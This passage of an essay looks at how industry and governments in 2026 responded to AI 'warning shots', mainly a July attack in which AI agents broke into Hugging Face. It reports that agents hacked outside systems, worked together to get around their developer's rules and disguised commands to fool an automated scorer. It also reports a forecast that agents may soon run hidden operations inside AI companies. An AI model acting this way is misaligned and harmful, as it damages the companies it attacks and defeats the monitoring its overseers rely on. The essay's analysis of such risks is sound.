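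Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of shocks that prompted unexpected responses. Scientists had worried for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Such research largely continued after Covid killed millions of people, even though experts couldn't rule out a laboratory leak as the source. By 2025, the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. People tend to respond to a shock with the plan they have ready, so Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prepare one for AI beforehand.

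They also compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model behaves badly, its developers usually train it until it misbehaves less often, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

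The mild response to the 2025 incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the incidents happened in laboratories and hurt nobody, so the response may have been about right. The events of July 2026 were a fairer test, because the agents broke into a real company.

### A major warning shot, and perhaps the last

In late August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get. This was a personal view, not METR's. Six months earlier, the typical cheating that researchers documented involved single agents editing tests or looking up answers. Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from that kind of cheating to an AI takeover.

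Cotra thought it might be the last because the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people. Even so, about 7% of the records the investigators read contained commands disguised as other commands. Agents trying to deceive human investigators could leave much less evidence, and companies might play down what remained. Cotra expected that within about six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company against its wishes.

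"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody knows how far there is to go. The prediction that there may be no further warnings is easier to check, but it is too early to tell whether it is right. Other incidents came to light in September and October, though several had begun before the attack on Hugging Face. Further warnings also depend on whether some systems act before they are strong enough to succeed.

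The attack did change the mind of at least one prominent optimist, the economist Joshua Gans. Gans had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing down a technology with such large benefits, and then really act. On August 30, after reading the investigators' report, Gans (2026) wrote in *It's worse* that the evidence had arrived much sooner than expected, and that the earlier argument "carries a responsibility" to change one's beliefs when the evidence appears.

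This is how waiting for evidence ought to work. Gans had said in advance what would justify action, which Grace recommends because it helps people notice if their standards are slipping. Waiting is a reasonable policy if the evidence arrives early enough to act on and somebody has prepared a response by then. Here the evidence came before a catastrophe, but no response was ready, and Gans admitted that there were no good options for dealing with the problem.

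The industry's first joint response was about computer security. By the end of August, AI companies had warned in an open letter of "a limited window" to strengthen defences before attacks by AI became far more common. They asked for more money for defenders and wider access to AI tools for finding weaknesses. Gans noticed that they didn't suggest slowing AI development. Better security is a sensible answer to the real danger of AI-enabled hacking, but it does much less about agents that work together to get around their own developer's rules. The companies' response looks rather like the kind of lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares expected people to draw.

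### Statements, promises and laws

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. A letter with that many names gets around the problem in the smoke-filled room, because nobody has to be the first to speak up. By September 6, agreement was forming even at the top of the industry, according to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026).

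| Date in 2026 | What happened | What force it had |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Request |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for a slower pace; the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk support the idea | Statement |
| September | The White House takes steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents | Government action, but no limits on developers |
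| September 29 | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary promise |
| By November 30 | Anthropic delays the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks | Voluntary action |
| November 30 | Amodei outlines a law; OpenAI's leaders propose shared limits | Statement |

Congress was not ready for the September appeal. On September 14, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that senators from both parties were holding talks and that OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies. A day later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

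The White House chose a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, Trump signed a binding order directing the federal government to call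 AI "Super Intelligence".

On November 30, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic has already begun working with some. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first, but he does want to limit the speed of development. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

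The effect of that wait depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the next model needs six months of work at today's speed, and using the new model would double that speed. Without the rule, the work takes three months. With a 90-day wait, the company does half the work at the old speed and the other half in six weeks, for a total of four and a half months. If the new model made research 100 times faster, the same work would take less than two days without the rule and just over three months with it. The rule therefore causes little delay at present and the most delay if AI research starts to accelerate sharply. But 90 days may not be long enough to prepare, since engineers in the earlier hacking example needed four months just to build the safeguards.

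Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the largest companies. He argued that big developers can easily afford audits and evaluators, but the many businesses that make small, specialised models can't. That is a fair objection to any rule that covers every model. A law could exempt weak models, but regulators would need a good way to identify them, and computing power is becoming a poor guide. VandeHei and Allen point out that small models carry risks too, especially if people can download and alter them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, want their companies to stop training new models altogether.

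On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next limit, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. None of these proposals was binding. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal as "no new laws, no real enforcement", though older laws such as California's SB 53 still applied.

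### Why agreement wasn't enough

Embarrassment explains little of this. By the evening of September 12, the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly agreed that the field was moving too fast, and each knew the others thought so. That is close to the common knowledge Yudkowsky said a fire alarm creates. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their training, but the companies kept building stronger models.

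The comparison with the smoke-filled room fails here because a student who walks out is safe whatever the others do, while a company that stops work is still exposed to whatever its rivals build and loses customers to them. Amodei concluded that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Yudkowsky's theory explains why people may be slow to speak up, but once they do, they still need somebody with the power to make everyone act together.

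Social pressure had not disappeared. In late October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a political liability. Basu summed up the terms of the September accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. This resembles Grace's prediction that once some people have sounded the alarm, the rest divide into camps, and a person's level of worry starts to show which camp they belong to. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

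The attack led to an outside investigation and new monitoring rules at OpenAI, and within two months the leaders of rival companies were asking for limits on their own work. "A collective shrug" no longer fairly describes how people respond to such warnings, though it still describes Congress's legislative response up to then.

Cryptographers reacted faster to a warning in their own field. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the latest encryption standards. Experts said the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen report that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group by December 2. Acting was easier for them than for politicians because they already agreed on what counts as an attack and could set up a committee without anyone giving up a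 lead over a competitor.

A new law would take far longer than a committee. If Cotra's six-month estimate is right, agents will be able to hide inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. Slightly more than half of those six months had passed by December 2.
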